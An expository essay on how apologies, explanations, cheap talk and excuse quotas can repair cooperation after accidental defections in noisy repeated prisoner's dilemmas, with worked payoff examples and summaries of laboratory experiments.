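# Apology, explanation and communication after errors in repeated cooperation

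## Accidental defection and what a message could repair

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a situation in which two parties would both gain by helping each other, but each would gain even more by taking the other's help and giving none. Neither has a reason to help if they play only once. When they meet repeatedly, each can make its help depend on how the other behaved last time, which is often enough to keep both helping. Game theorists call this direct reciprocity and use it to explain how cooperation can last without courts or police to enforce it.

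Reciprocity works badly when people make mistakes. If an email is lost or a train runs late, the other side sees only that it did not get what it expected. If it retaliates, the first party has a grievance too. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, retell the case of a South Korean airliner that strayed over the Soviet Union. The Soviets shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard, and the Cold War escalated sharply for a short time afterwards. Whether two parties can stop such a spiral depends partly on what they can tell each other after the error, and on whether those messages deserve to be believed.

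### A game with slips

Two players, Ann and Ben, play a repeated game in which both choose at the same time each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates loses c = 1 and gives the partner b = 3. Defecting changes neither player's payoff. So each earns 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other loses 1. After every round the game continues with probability w = 0.9, so it lasts ten rounds on average.

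*Noise* is a known chance that an action comes out, or looks to the partner, different from what the player intended. In Ann and Ben's game, noise affects the action itself, with a chance e = 0.05 that a player does the opposite of what they intended. An *accidental defection* is a defection by a player who meant to cooperate. When both players always mean to cooperate, about one round in ten contains an accidental defection, and slightly more than half of all games contain at least one.

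Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, distinguish this kind of error, mis-implementation, from misperception, in which a player acts as intended but the partner sees the action wrongly. The difference matters for apologies because a player whose action misfires may well know it, but one whose partner misread a good deed doesn't know that anything needs explaining. Ann and Ben both see what each of them did (economists call this public monitoring), and each notices their own slips, but Ben can't see what Ann meant to do.

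### One slip between two tit-for-tat players

Tit-for-tat, the simplest reciprocal strategy, won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Suppose Ann and Ben both use it and Ann defects by accident in round 2.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Ann earns | Ben earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 2 | 2 |
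| 2 | defects (slip) | cooperates | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | −1 | 3 |

In round 3, Ben defects in response to Ann's slip, while Ann copies his earlier cooperation and cooperates. In round 4, Ann defects in response to Ben's defection. Neither of them wanted to start a fight, but their strategies have no way to stop one. Only another slip ends the alternation, and it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation.

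The long-run figures arise because each player copies the partner's previous move with a 5% chance of error (e = 0.05), so by round t the initial intention to cooperate has been exposed to t chances of error. The probability that a player cooperates in round t is therefore (1 + (1 − 2e)^t)/2. Expected earnings are 1 + 0.9^t, which is 1.9 in the first round and 1.35 in the tenth, and approaches 1 in the long run. In that limit, each player cooperates half the time, and all four combinations of moves are equally common. Two players who always mean to cooperate, whatever the other did, each cooperate in 95% of rounds and earn 0.95 × (3 − 1) = 1.9 on average in every round.

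The limit does not depend on how the game began. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, show this for any pair of strategies with finite memory once errors occur. The limit also does not depend on e, as long as e is above zero; a smaller e only delays the decline. In this sense, tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise, as Molander (1985) found in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*. Most of Ann and Ben's games end well before the limit, so their expected loss is milder. They can expect 14.7 points each over a whole game, against 19 for a pair who always mean to cooperate.

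Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, computed payoffs over 100 rounds for the same costs, benefits and error rate, with the players moving in turn. Two tit-for-tat players earned 104.5 points each and two unconditional cooperators earned 190.0 each, nearly the same gap per round.

Suppose that nothing else goes wrong after Ann's slip, and weight each later round by the chance that the game reaches it. If Ben lets the slip pass, Ann can expect 21 points and Ben 17, counting from the round of the slip. If he retaliates and the alternation continues, Ann can expect 11.1 and Ben 8.9, which is 18 fewer in total than if he had let it pass. Ben loses 3 points from the slip itself and about 8 more from his decision to punish it.

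Accidental defections also reduce cooperation when people play. Van Lange and colleagues analysed the choices of 184 people who played 53 rounds with a programmed partner, giving away up to ten coins a round, each worth twice as much to the receiver as to the giver. With a tit-for-tat partner and no noise, people gave 7.63 coins on average. When the computer took two coins off a gift in every sixth round or so, the average fell to between 4.60 and 5.47, depending on whose gifts it cut, and people thought worse of their partner. The participants knew that such cuts would happen, but they had no way of saying which ones they had not intended.

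### How likely is it that a defection was an accident?

If Ben knew that Ann had defected by accident, retaliating would make no sense. But if he always forgives a partner who defects on purpose, he gets −1 a round, so he needs some idea of whether a defection was deliberate.

Let q be the share of partners who mean to cooperate in a given round. An accidental defection needs a partner who means well and slips, with probability q·e. A deliberate one needs a partner who means to defect and does not slip, with probability (1 − q)(1 − e). The chance that an observed defection was an accident is therefore

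q·e / (q·e + (1 − q)(1 − e)).

If q = 0.9, then 900 of every 1,000 partners mean to cooperate, and 45 of them defect by accident. Of the 100 who mean to defect, 95 do. Ben therefore sees 140 defections, of which 45 are accidents, a share of 0.32. Even when nine out of ten partners mean well, a defection is more likely to be deliberate than accidental.

Mahadew and Shock (2026) build software agents that make this inference as they play. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, they show that a single observed defection is more likely to be accidental than deliberate only if q exceeds 1 − e. For Ben, that threshold is 0.95. A higher error rate makes any one defection more likely to be an accident, and at e = 0.15 the chance rises to 0.61.

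A good record raises q for a particular partner. Au and Nau quote a British officer's story from the First World War. A salvo landed while soldiers of both sides were standing on their parapets, and a German then climbed back up, shouted an apology and blamed the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau attribute the apology's success to its consistency with the German infantry's earlier behaviour. If q is 0.99, the chance of an accident is already 0.84 before any apology, so little further persuasion was needed.

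q can also fall, and a falling q is probably how noise does its worst damage. When two of Mahadew and Shock's agents played each other, they did well at 5% noise, but between 10% and 15% their cooperation collapsed, to about a quarter of rounds. The agents had not become much worse at telling slips from hostility: over a window of five rounds the evidence would still have separated the two about 97% of the time. The partner's intentions had really changed, because retaliation for an accident is itself a deliberate defection. (Mahadew and Shock gave their agents the exact noise rate, a luxury real parties seldom have.) In Ann and Ben's game, a drop in q from 0.9 to 0.75 takes the chance of an accident from 0.32 down to 0.14. A message should do most good early, before retaliation has made the suspicion true.

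### Repair without words

Players can repair some of the damage from an accidental defection without sending a message. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compare three ways to do this: generosity, contrition, and a strategy called Pavlov that switches its choice whenever the last payoff was low. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players who had not adapted to noise. When the other players had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even quicker at restoring cooperation.

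Generosity means giving back a little more than one got. In the coin experiment, a partner who returned one coin more than it had received kept people's gifts at 6.30 to 6.81 under noise, close to the 6.77 without noise. Zagorsky and colleagues' generous strategy, Forgiver, answers a defection with one defection and then offers cooperation again, whatever the other player does. Two Forgivers earn 174.8 points each over 100 rounds, far more than a tit-for-tat pair. But Forgiver loses 36.1 points against a player who always defects, while tit-for-tat ends 5.1 ahead.

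Contrition requires the player who slipped to repair cooperation. If Ann knows that she defected by accident, she lets Ben retaliate once without hitting back, and then both cooperate. Yi and colleagues searched all strategies that remember two rounds for ones that correct errors without inviting repeated exploitation, and found a related but stranger rule. After her own slip, Ann does the opposite of Ben's last move until cooperation returns, or until Ben defects twice in a row while she cooperates. If Ben follows the same rule, both defect in the first round after the slip, only Ben defects in the second, and both cooperate again in the third. Both rules need a player who notices her own error. Players in Zagorsky and colleagues' model don't notice theirs, so they could not be contrite or apologise.

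Ben can also wait. Au and Nau's program learns a partner's habits, treats a sudden departure from them as possible noise, and updates its model of the partner only if the departure persists. Au and Nau entered nine versions in a 2005 tournament with 10% noise. All nine finished in the top 25 of 165 programs, and the best came third, behind two programs that other entries had helped to win.

The value of a message depends on which of these habits the players already have. Compared with Ben letting the slip pass, the pair loses 18 points under the tit-for-tat alternation, about 5 under Yi and colleagues' rule, and 1.8 under contrition. A believable message therefore helps strict reciprocators a great deal, but it saves players who already make amends through their actions only one round of retaliation.

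### Who else claims an accident?

Suppose Ann can now speak, and every player who defects by accident says so. Deliberate defectors can say it too, and they have a motive, because an exploiter whom Ben always forgives would earn 3 a round, while an honest cooperator earns 2. Van Lange and colleagues call this noise as an excuse, and give the example of someone who arrives late and exaggerates the traffic.

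Let L be the share of deliberate defectors who also claim an accident. Among those who make the claim, the chance that it is true is

q·e / (q·e + L(1 − q)(1 − e)).

Of the 140 defections, 45 were accidental and 95 were deliberate. If L = 1, all 95 deliberate defectors also claim an accident, so the chance that a claimed accident was real is 0.32, the same as before anyone spoke. This is *pooling*, in which both kinds of defector send the same signal and Ben learns nothing from it. If L = 0.2, only 19 deliberate defectors lie, so 45 of the 64 claims are true and the chance is 0.70. If L = 0, every claim is true, and the claim is a *separating signal*, one that accidental defectors find worth sending and deliberate ones do not. A claim is more likely to be true than false when L is below 0.47.

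Anything that makes an apology credible has to lower L, preferably without preventing people who defected by accident from sending the signal. If only half of them manage to send it, L = 0.2 gives the same chance, 0.54, as L = 0.4 would if they all did. To Ben, the other half look just like people who had no excuse.

### Four signals

Ann could send a free message, pay for her apology, explain what happened, or hand over a record that Ben can check.

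| Signal | What it costs | Who bears the cost | What stops a liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free message ("that was an accident") | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing in the message; only the receiver's later treatment of it, such as a quota on excuses |
| Costly apology | A sum that the sender destroys or pays to the victim | The sender | The price, if it is more than a deliberate defector gains from forgiveness |
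| Explanation | The effort of giving it and judging it | Both sides, usually a little | Facts that the receiver knows or can find out; nothing, if nobody can check the account |
| Verifiable evidence | Keeping, sharing and auditing records | Whoever keeps the record and whoever checks it | The difficulty of forgery; a liar can still withhold the record |

Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* if it is free, non-binding and unverifiable. A costly apology can take the form of *compensation*, where the victim gains what the sender loses. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) includes both in a prisoner's dilemma for AI language models. An apology is free by default, but the apologising model may also take on extra penalty points to reduce its opponent's penalty by the same number.

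Real apologies tend to mix the four. The German on the parapet sent a message that in itself required no sacrifice, and he included an explanation. He arguably made a sacrifice too, since he had to stand up in front of British rifles to deliver it.

The sender loses the same amount whether she destroys her points or hands them over, but the pair loses only if she destroys them. When Ann compensates Ben, points move from her to him and their total stays the same. If they are contrite players who stood to lose only 1.8 points between them from the quarrel, an apology that destroys 2 points leaves them worse off than the quarrel would have.

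## Cheap talk: when a free claim of accident can be believed

"That was an accident" costs Ann nothing to say, and there is a simple argument that Ben should ignore it.

1. The claim is free, whether it is true or false.
2. Ann gains if Ben believes it, whether it is true or false.
3. Ben has nothing to check it against.

If all three premises hold, deliberate defectors will claim an accident as readily as everyone else. The result is pooling, and the chance that Ann is telling the truth stays at 0.32. Anyone who thinks a free apology can work therefore has to reject at least one of the premises.

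Each of these assumptions can be false. A claim that is free today may use up one of a limited number of excuses, and people who dislike lying feel worse making a false claim than a true one (the idea behind *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*). Ann may gain little from a false claim if she and Ben want roughly the same thing, or if the rules of the game give her the same payoff whatever she says. Ben may be able to compare her claim with what somebody else saw, or check a few claims at random.

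### Shared interests

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a company with a demanding job and an easy one, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth about her ability and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and nobody can monitor her performance, she wants it whatever her ability, so the company can't rely on what she says. The paper calls a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. Ann's claim of accident is not self-signalling, because she would want to be forgiven even if she had defected deliberately.

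Ben could more easily believe Ann's claim of accident if he responded to accidents with something she could have too much of. Suppose a fault in shared equipment caused part of Ann's failure and her own carelessness caused the rest. The fault's share, t, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only Ann knows it. Ben decides how large a repair the two of them will pay for, and he wants its size to match t. Ann wants a repair of size t + 0.1, because a bigger repair makes her look less careless, but she doesn't want to pay for a huge one. Each of them loses the square of the difference between the repair's size and the size they wanted.

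If Ben took Ann's figures at face value, she would add 0.1. If he subtracted 0.1, she would add 0.2, and so on, so he can't believe any exact figure. He can believe a choice between two vague statements. Suppose he answers "mostly the equipment" with a repair of 0.65 and "mostly me" with a repair of 0.15. If t is 0.2, Ann wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she says "mostly me". The dividing line is at t = 0.3, where she wants 0.4, halfway between the two repairs. The repairs also suit Ben, because they are the averages of t below and above that line.

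For a bias of d instead of 0.1, the line lies at 0.5 − 2d. At d = 0.25 it reaches zero, Ann always blames the equipment, and Ben learns nothing. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that communication in problems like this always takes the same form, with the speaker revealing only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the listener does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike. (The proof that such equilibria exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*. The theorem stands.)

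Ann's confession is more precise than "mostly the equipment", since it narrows t to a range of 0.3 rather than 0.7. But this kind of compromise isn't possible with a bare claim of accident in the original game, because a deliberate defector there never gets more forgiveness than she wants.

Apologies usually include a promise as well, such as "It was an accident, and I'll cooperate from now on." Farrell and Rabin have a separate test for promises, which they call self-committing if the speaker would want to keep them once the listener believed them. Ann's promise passes this test if there is no noise and Ben will cooperate until her next defection and never again after that. If he believes her, she expects 20 points from keeping the promise and 3 from breaking it. The promise still isn't self-signalling, because even if Ann planned to defect at once, she would want Ben to believe it and cooperate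 for one more round. Even so, Farrell and Rabin note that in a similar case, where one firm invites another to collude, antitrust law and experiments both suggest that such talk helps.

Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, simulated populations in which players could signal an intention to cooperate before a single round and then copied the strategies of those who earned more. Players who signalled and then defected took over when anyone could meet anyone, imitation was strong and strategic thinking did not reduce payoffs. When strategic thinking reduced payoffs slightly, defectors who sent no signal eventually replaced them, probably because nobody was left to deceive. On a grid where players met only their four neighbours, some cooperators survived, but which ones depended on the temptation to defect and how much strategic thinking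 reduced payoffs. The signals were promises made before play, but liars have the same motive to imitate an honest excuse afterwards.

Ben may ignore even a claim that passes every test. If he ignores everything Ann says, she has no reason to say anything informative, and if nothing she says is informative, he has no reason to listen. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Farrell and Rabin think it an implausible prediction for people who share a language. Such listeners start from what the words ordinarily mean, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

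### Why Ben may punish an accident he believes in

Ann and Ben both see every move, so messages can add little. Awaya and Krishna (2019) point out in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* that under public monitoring, messages don't change the set of equilibrium payoffs the players can reach, however patient they are. This holds for perfect public equilibria, in which each player's strategy depends only on what everyone has seen and remains a best reply after any history. It also requires that all messages are public, and that players without messages can base their choices on a random event they all observe, such as a coin toss.

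Very patient players hardly need messages. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which such players can reach any feasible payoffs that leave each of them at least as well off as they could guarantee alone. The main condition is that players can statistically distinguish one player's deviation from another's using public outcomes. Ann and Ben can do this easily because they can see which of them defected.

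Suppose Ann always intends to cooperate and Ben knows it. Any defection by her is then an accident, so he learns nothing new from her apology. But he still can't leave every defection unpunished, because if he did, she would have no reason to keep intending to cooperate.

Each defection saves Ann 1 point, so Ben's retaliation must take at least 1 point from her per defection on average. Suppose he retaliates by meaning to defect for one round while Ann means to cooperate. His chance of helping her then falls from 0.95 to 0.05, a drop of 0.9, and the game has a 0.9 chance of reaching that round. Each retaliation therefore takes an expected 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43 points from her, so Ben must retaliate after about 41% of her defections, using a public coin to decide which, and he can forgive the rest.

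He is then punishing a partner he knows is innocent. If Ann could lower the 41% by saying the right words, she would defect on purpose and say them. So a free excuse is still a problem even when Ben is sure it is true, because if he excused every accident, he would also excuse every future betrayal that looked like one.

Awaya and Krishna describe one exception, which Michihiro Kandori found in 2003. Players sometimes choose at random between actions, and then only they know what they chose. Messages about those private choices can make cooperation possible under weaker conditions than public signals alone require. An apology is a message of this kind because it reports an intention that only Ann knows, but it can help only if Ann's intentions vary.

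### Comparing notes

Players have more to tell each other under private monitoring, where each sees a noisy signal that the other doesn't. Suppose Ben receives a bad signal about Ann when he expects her to be cooperating. He will probably conclude that the signal is wrong, and since Ann doesn't know he received it, retaliation would look to her like an unprovoked attack. Ben does better to ignore the signal, but if he ignores every bad signal, Ann can defect without being punished.

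In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) give this as the reason simple strategies can't sustain cooperation under private monitoring. They also list theorems, including Ben-Porath and Kahneman's (1996), showing that repeated communication enlarges the set of equilibria. In 1998 Compte, and separately Kandori and Matsushima, proved that sufficiently patient players who can talk can come arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs that each of them would accept. Awaya and Krishna note that those proofs need at least three players, so the results don't cover a pair like Ann and Ben. Awaya and Krishna also credit Takuo Sugaya with proving in 2015 that very patient players can do nearly as well without talking, in very general conditions, so they hold the players' patience fixed and ask whether talk helps.

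One of their examples uses the same payoffs as Ann and Ben's game. In it, cooperating means researching a question with two equally likely answers. A player who does the work finds the right answer 99% of the time, and a player who shirks can only guess. Neither sees whether the other worked. If they can't talk, nothing Ben observes depends on Ann's effort, so she has no reason to work. Ben has no reason to work either, so both shirk and earn nothing.

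Suppose they now announce their answers after each round, and both stop cooperating for good the first time they disagree. If both work, they disagree in about 2% of rounds. With a continuation chance of 0.9, each can expect about 17 points, compared with 20 if they never disagreed. If Ann shirks once, she gains 1 point in that round, but her answer will match Ben's only half the time, whatever she announces, so her expected total drops to 10.6. She also has no reason to do the work and then lie about her answer, because lying makes disagreement far more likely.

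Ann loses nothing by making her announcement, and Ben can't verify it, but he can compare it with his own. A shirker wants to give the right answer but doesn't know what it is. The method is harsh, though, because two honest players who play long enough will eventually disagree by bad luck, and nothing either says can then repair the damage.

Comparison also helps only if a player learns something by cooperating that she couldn't learn by defecting. Awaya and Krishna reverse the example so that the players' signals agree reliably only when both defect. Ann can then defect and announce the result of a coin toss, and her announcements will look just like an honest cooperator's. Cooperation is impossible in that game, with or without talk.

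Spector (2015) models cartels whose members exchange self-reported sales figures to check whether everyone is keeping to an agreed market share. After an unexpected swing, the firms can use the reports to reallocate market shares, so they have less need of price wars to discipline each other. This can work even if the true figures come out later. Members of the American sugar-refining cartel met weekly, partly to establish whether anyone had cheated, according to a history that Dvorak and Fehrler cite.

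### Reports that cost the reporter nothing either way

In Awaya and Krishna's model, players tell the truth because a lie would probably be detected. A rule can also lead players to report honestly when their lies would never be detected, if it gives them the same payoff whichever report they make.

Suppose that players always act as they intend, but each misreads the other's action with probability 0.05 and learns the score only when the game is over. Ben thinks he saw Ann defect. He would accuse her falsely if accusing her raised his payoff, and he would keep quiet about real defections if punishing her lowered it. In the appendix to the published version of their paper, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) construct a rule that removes both temptations. Adapted to Ann and Ben's payoffs, it works as follows.

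1. Both players cooperate, and after each round each reports what the other seemed to do.
2. A public coin picks one of the two reports, and the players disregard the other.
3. If the chosen report is good, they carry on. If the coin picks Ben's report and he says that Ann defected, her punishment begins.
4. With a chance of 54%, it opens with a round in which both defect. In the next round (or at once, if they skip that one), Ann cooperates and Ben defects.
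5. Ben reports again. If he says that Ann cooperated, they return to normal. If he says that she didn't, the punishment starts over.

Ben has a 54% chance of losing about 2 points in the opening round, which cancels out the roughly 1.1 points his free defection earns him over carrying on as normal. He therefore expects 19.1 points from then on whether or not he accuses Ann. Accusing her doesn't protect him from her accusation, because the coin alone determines whether hers counts. Dvorak and Fehrler balance the gain and loss differently for the payoffs in their own experiment, with one certain round of mutual defection and a 5% chance of another.

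A punishment takes about 4 points from Ann, so she is not indifferent. If she defects, she saves 1 point but raises the chance of punishment by 0.45, so she loses 1.6 points on average. The rule therefore deters her, even though it relies on reports that nobody can check.

The weakness is that Ben has no reason to tell the truth either. A small grudge would be enough to make him lie, though a slight dislike of lying would keep him honest. In their earlier version, Dvorak and Fehrler report some theoretical reassurance from Yuval Heller. He showed in 2017 that equilibria with truthful reports can be evolutionarily stable, unlike the cooperative equilibria that theorists had analysed for private monitoring without communication.

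If Ben applied the same method to Ann's apologies, he would have to treat her equally well after either answer to get an honest one about whether she meant to defect. He might still learn something useful, such as whether the equipment needs repair, but he couldn't let her off for saying it was an accident.

### A quota on excuses

Ben could instead accept every claim of accident without question up to some limit, and punish Ann heavily if she goes over it. A false claim within the limit still brings no immediate penalty, but it leaves her with one fewer claim to use for a real accident.

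Over 100 rounds with e = 0.05, a player who always means to cooperate can expect 5 accidents. If the limit is 9, she will exceed it by bad luck about 3% of the time. A cheat will also have about 5 real accidents, so she can expect about 4 excuses to be left for deliberate defections. Each of these defections gains her 1 point, for an average of about 0.04 points a round. If Ben believed every excuse, she could gain 1 point in every round.

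The cheat's gain per round shrinks as the window grows. Over n rounds, the number of accidents has a standard deviation of √(n·e·(1 − e)), so the slack Ben must leave for bad luck grows only with the square root of n. A window 100 times as long needs about 10 times the slack, so the gain per round falls to about a tenth.

| Rounds in the window | Accidents expected | Limit on excuses | Chance of punishing an honest player | Excuses left for a cheat | Cheat's gain per round |
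|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.25 | 3 | 3.4% | 1.75 | 0.070 |
| 100 | 5 | 9 | 2.8% | 4 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 63 | 2.9% | 13 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 541 | 3.0% | 41 | 0.004 |

Roy Radner analysed this way of judging people in 1985 and called it a review strategy. An employer who can't observe effort waits for a long run of results and judges them together, since luck tends to even out. In 2007 Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein applied a similar idea to reports. Their method links many separate decisions and requires each person's answers to match the frequencies that everyone knows to expect. Anyone who lies about one case uses up an answer they may need for another.

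Quotas have practical drawbacks. Ben loses 3 points for every point a cheat gains, so he loses 12 points over 100 rounds to her 4 spare excuses. He also needs to know the noise rate. If he sets the limit at 9 because he thinks the rate is 0.05, but it is really 0.08, he will wrongly punish an honest player 28% of the time.

The relationship also has to last long enough. With a limit of 2 over ten rounds, the average length of Ann and Ben's game, an honest player would be wrongly punished only about 1% of the time, but a cheat would have 1.5 spare excuses, worth 0.15 points a round. She could still gain far more without a limit.

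Ben may not need Ann's excuses. He sees every defection, so he could count defections and ignore what she says, which fits the result that messages add nothing under public monitoring. Her excuses matter more if her failures differ in ways that only she can see. Suppose cooperating is easy for her in most rounds and ruinous in a few. A quota then gives her a reason to save her excuses for the ruinous rounds, and Ben, who can't tell which those are, can leave the choice to her.

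### Talking one's way out of punishment

All these schemes rely on punishment, but players who can talk may agree to skip it. Suppose Ann and Ben have agreed to follow any defection with five rounds of mutual defection. Ann defects, and then says, "This will hurt both of us. Let's start again." Each would earn 2 points a round by starting again and nothing during the punishment, so Ben does better by agreeing. But if he always agrees, Ann gains an extra point from each defection and is never punished, so she will defect again.

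Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin turned this problem into a formal requirement in 1989. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if the players never reach a point where both would rather switch to what it prescribes at some other point. An equilibrium that calls for five rounds of mutual defection fails this test, because both players would rather go back to the cooperative phase.

Ben could refuse to discuss it and treat anything Ann says after a defection as noise. This is babbling again, but it is hard to believe when she is proposing something that would plainly benefit them both. He could also agree some of the time, since he needs to retaliate after only about 41% of defections in the game with slips. But he would have to choose at random which defections to punish, however well Ann argued her case.

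A punishment that Ben doesn't want to cancel is safer. In the simplest one that Dvorak and Fehrler describe, for players who see each other's actions perfectly, the defector cooperates for one round while the victim defects. Ben then earns 3 points instead of 2, so Ann has nothing to offer him for calling it off. She gained 1 point by defecting and now loses 3, or 2.7 after allowing for the chance that the game ends first. She will still accept the punishment, because she can then expect 17 points from that round on, compared with only 15.3 if she defects again and faces the same punishment a round later. Contrite tit-for-tat already works in much the same way.

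The rule for honest reports is harder to protect. Its opening round of mutual defection is meant to stop Ben from profiting by an accusation, but once the coin toss triggers that round, both players would rather skip it. If they always skipped it, Ben would gain about a point from every accusation that counted, so he would have a reason to invent some.

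## What free messages do in noisy laboratory games

In theory, free messages shouldn't expand what players can achieve when both see the same noisy actions. But people talk after mistakes and often believe each other. Experimenters have studied how much talking helps by having people play repeated dilemmas in which a computer sometimes reverses their choices.

### When players can see what the partner meant

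Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, used games in which the computer flipped each choice with probability 1/8. Each game continued after every round with probability 7/8, so it lasted eight rounds on average. In the main condition, the screen showed both what the partner had chosen and what the computer had carried out, so participants didn't have to take the partner's word for what they had intended. Other participants saw only the actions carried out, or played without errors.

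Showing players what their partner had intended raised cooperation to its level in games without errors. More than two-thirds of the participants used strategies that depended only on what their partner had meant to do. They also tended to look back no further than the previous round. People look further back when intentions are hidden, and Rand and colleagues suggest that many do so to work out what their partner intended.

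Cooperation rose whether the benefit to the partner was 4 times the cooperator's cost or only 1.5 times. At the lower ratio, about 15% of participants still punished defections that they could see were accidents. At the higher ratio, nobody seems to have done this, and about 19% did not punish even a deliberate defection if the computer had happened to turn it into cooperation.

This is roughly the most that an honest message could achieve, since participants didn't have to take anyone's word. However, 210 of the 338 participants were in comparison groups from an earlier experiment by the same researchers, so the conditions didn't run side by side.

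### "I chose A"

Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, showed participants what their partner claimed to have intended instead of what the partner had actually intended. They recruited 312 people at the University of Nottingham and used the same error rate and continuation probability. Participants played between 8 and 20 games, with a new partner for each game. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner received 4 points in some sessions (a ratio of 2) and 3 in others (a ratio of 1.5).

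In half the sessions, players also had to send one of two messages every round, "I chose A" or "I chose B", where A meant cooperation. The partner saw the message only after making their own choice, next to the action the computer had carried out.

Players chose their message before they knew whether an error would change their action, so they couldn't apologise for an accident or explain it. But when a defection arrived with the message "I chose A", the message implied that the defection was an accident.

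| | Ratio 2 | Ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to cooperate in the first round, without messages | 47% | 39% |
| Meant to cooperate in the first round, with messages | 60% | 28% |
| Meant to cooperate over all rounds, without messages | 33% | 25% |
| Meant to cooperate over all rounds, with messages | 44% | 21% |
| Messages that matched the sender's choice | 78% | 68% |
| Claimed accidents that were real | 24% | 8% |
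| Claimed accidents that the partner answered with honest cooperation | 33% | 14% |

Messages clearly helped at the higher ratio, but the evidence that they did harm at the lower ratio is weaker. The overall drop there could easily be due to chance (p = 0.313), and the first-round drop is borderline (p = 0.063).

Most of the gain at the higher ratio was already there in the first round, before anything had gone wrong or anyone had read a message from their new partner, so it can't all come from repairing mistakes. Players must have expected the messages to make cooperation safer later. Arechar and colleagues think the main obstacle without messages was that players didn't know what kind of partner they had. At this ratio, cooperating is the best reply to a partner who will reciprocate, but it is too risky if half of the partners always defect.

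### How much the claim was worth

The formula from the first section shows how much the message added. At the ratio of 2, players meant to cooperate in 44% of rounds (q = 0.44), and e is 0.125. Without a message, the chance that a defection was an accident would be 10%. Players sent "I chose A" with 39% of their deliberate defections (L = 0.39), so the message raises the chance to 22%, close to the 24% in the table. At the ratio of 1.5, the message raises the chance from 4% to 9%.

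The claim therefore more than doubled the probability that a defection was an accident at both ratios, but it was still much more likely to be a lie than the truth. Deliberate defectors lied about equally often at both ratios (L was 0.40 at the lower ratio), but they made up more of the people claiming an accident at the lower ratio, so the claim was less credible there.

Perhaps more surprisingly, people admitted to 60% of their deliberate defections. The first time they defected in a game, they admitted it a little under half the time. They became more candid later, mainly after their partner had openly defected. Arechar and colleagues suggest that people may dislike lying, or may want their partner to understand that a defection is a punishment. Nearly everyone lied at least once, but more than half of the players lied in at most 30% of rounds.

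Players did respond to the messages. When a partner cooperated and said so, then defected in the next round, the response depended on the message sent with the defection. At the ratio of 2, people cooperated with that partner 52% of the time if the message was "I chose A" and 29% of the time if it was "I chose B". At the ratio of 1.5, the figures were 31% and 14%. Earlier play may explain some of this gap, because an openly admitted defection is often retaliation, so the person receiving the message may already have been defecting.

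### The second claim in a row

People cooperated much less often after a repeated excuse. If the partner had also defected and claimed "I chose A" in the previous round, people cooperated 16% of the time at the higher ratio and 7% at the lower one.

This makes sense as a matter of probability. Suppose everyone who claims an accident either always means to cooperate or always means to defect and lies about it, and a partner who has made a single claim has a 24% chance of being honest. An honest partner's action comes out as cooperation 7/8 of the time, and a liar's 1/8 of the time. The chance of honesty then rises to 69% if the partner cooperated in the round before the claim, and falls to 4% if they made the same claim in that round too.

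Arechar and colleagues also estimated which strategies people used. At the higher ratio, the most common one punished an admitted defection at once but waited for two claimed accidents in a row before retaliating. It accounted for an estimated 30% of players. This works a little like the quota on excuses in the previous section, with a limit of one. (The estimates are rough. The strategies failed to predict 26% to 30% of what players did.)

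### Why the message needed something to build on

The payoffs explain much of the difference between the two ratios. A strategy called Grim cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. The table compares a player's expected payoffs from following Grim and from always defecting, when the partner follows Grim. The figures are totals for the whole game, in points above what constant mutual defection would bring.

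| | Follow Grim | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio 2, intentions hidden | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Ratio 1.5, intentions hidden | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Ratio 1.5, intentions visible | 6.0 | 2.3 |

At the ratio of 1.5, noise ruins cooperation between two Grim players so quickly that a defector has little to lose. Each round there is a 23% chance that at least one of them defects by accident and triggers the punishment. If they could see each other's intentions, accidents would no longer trigger it, and cooperating would be worthwhile again. This is why Rand and colleagues could find more cooperation at this ratio when players saw intentions.

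Honest messages would have the same effect as visible intentions. But as in Ann and Ben's game, players can't safely excuse every claimed accident, and at the ratio of 1.5, punishment based on actions alone isn't enough to make cooperation worthwhile. At the ratio of 2 it is enough, so cooperation is an equilibrium even without messages, and messages can help people reach it and respond less harshly when something goes wrong.

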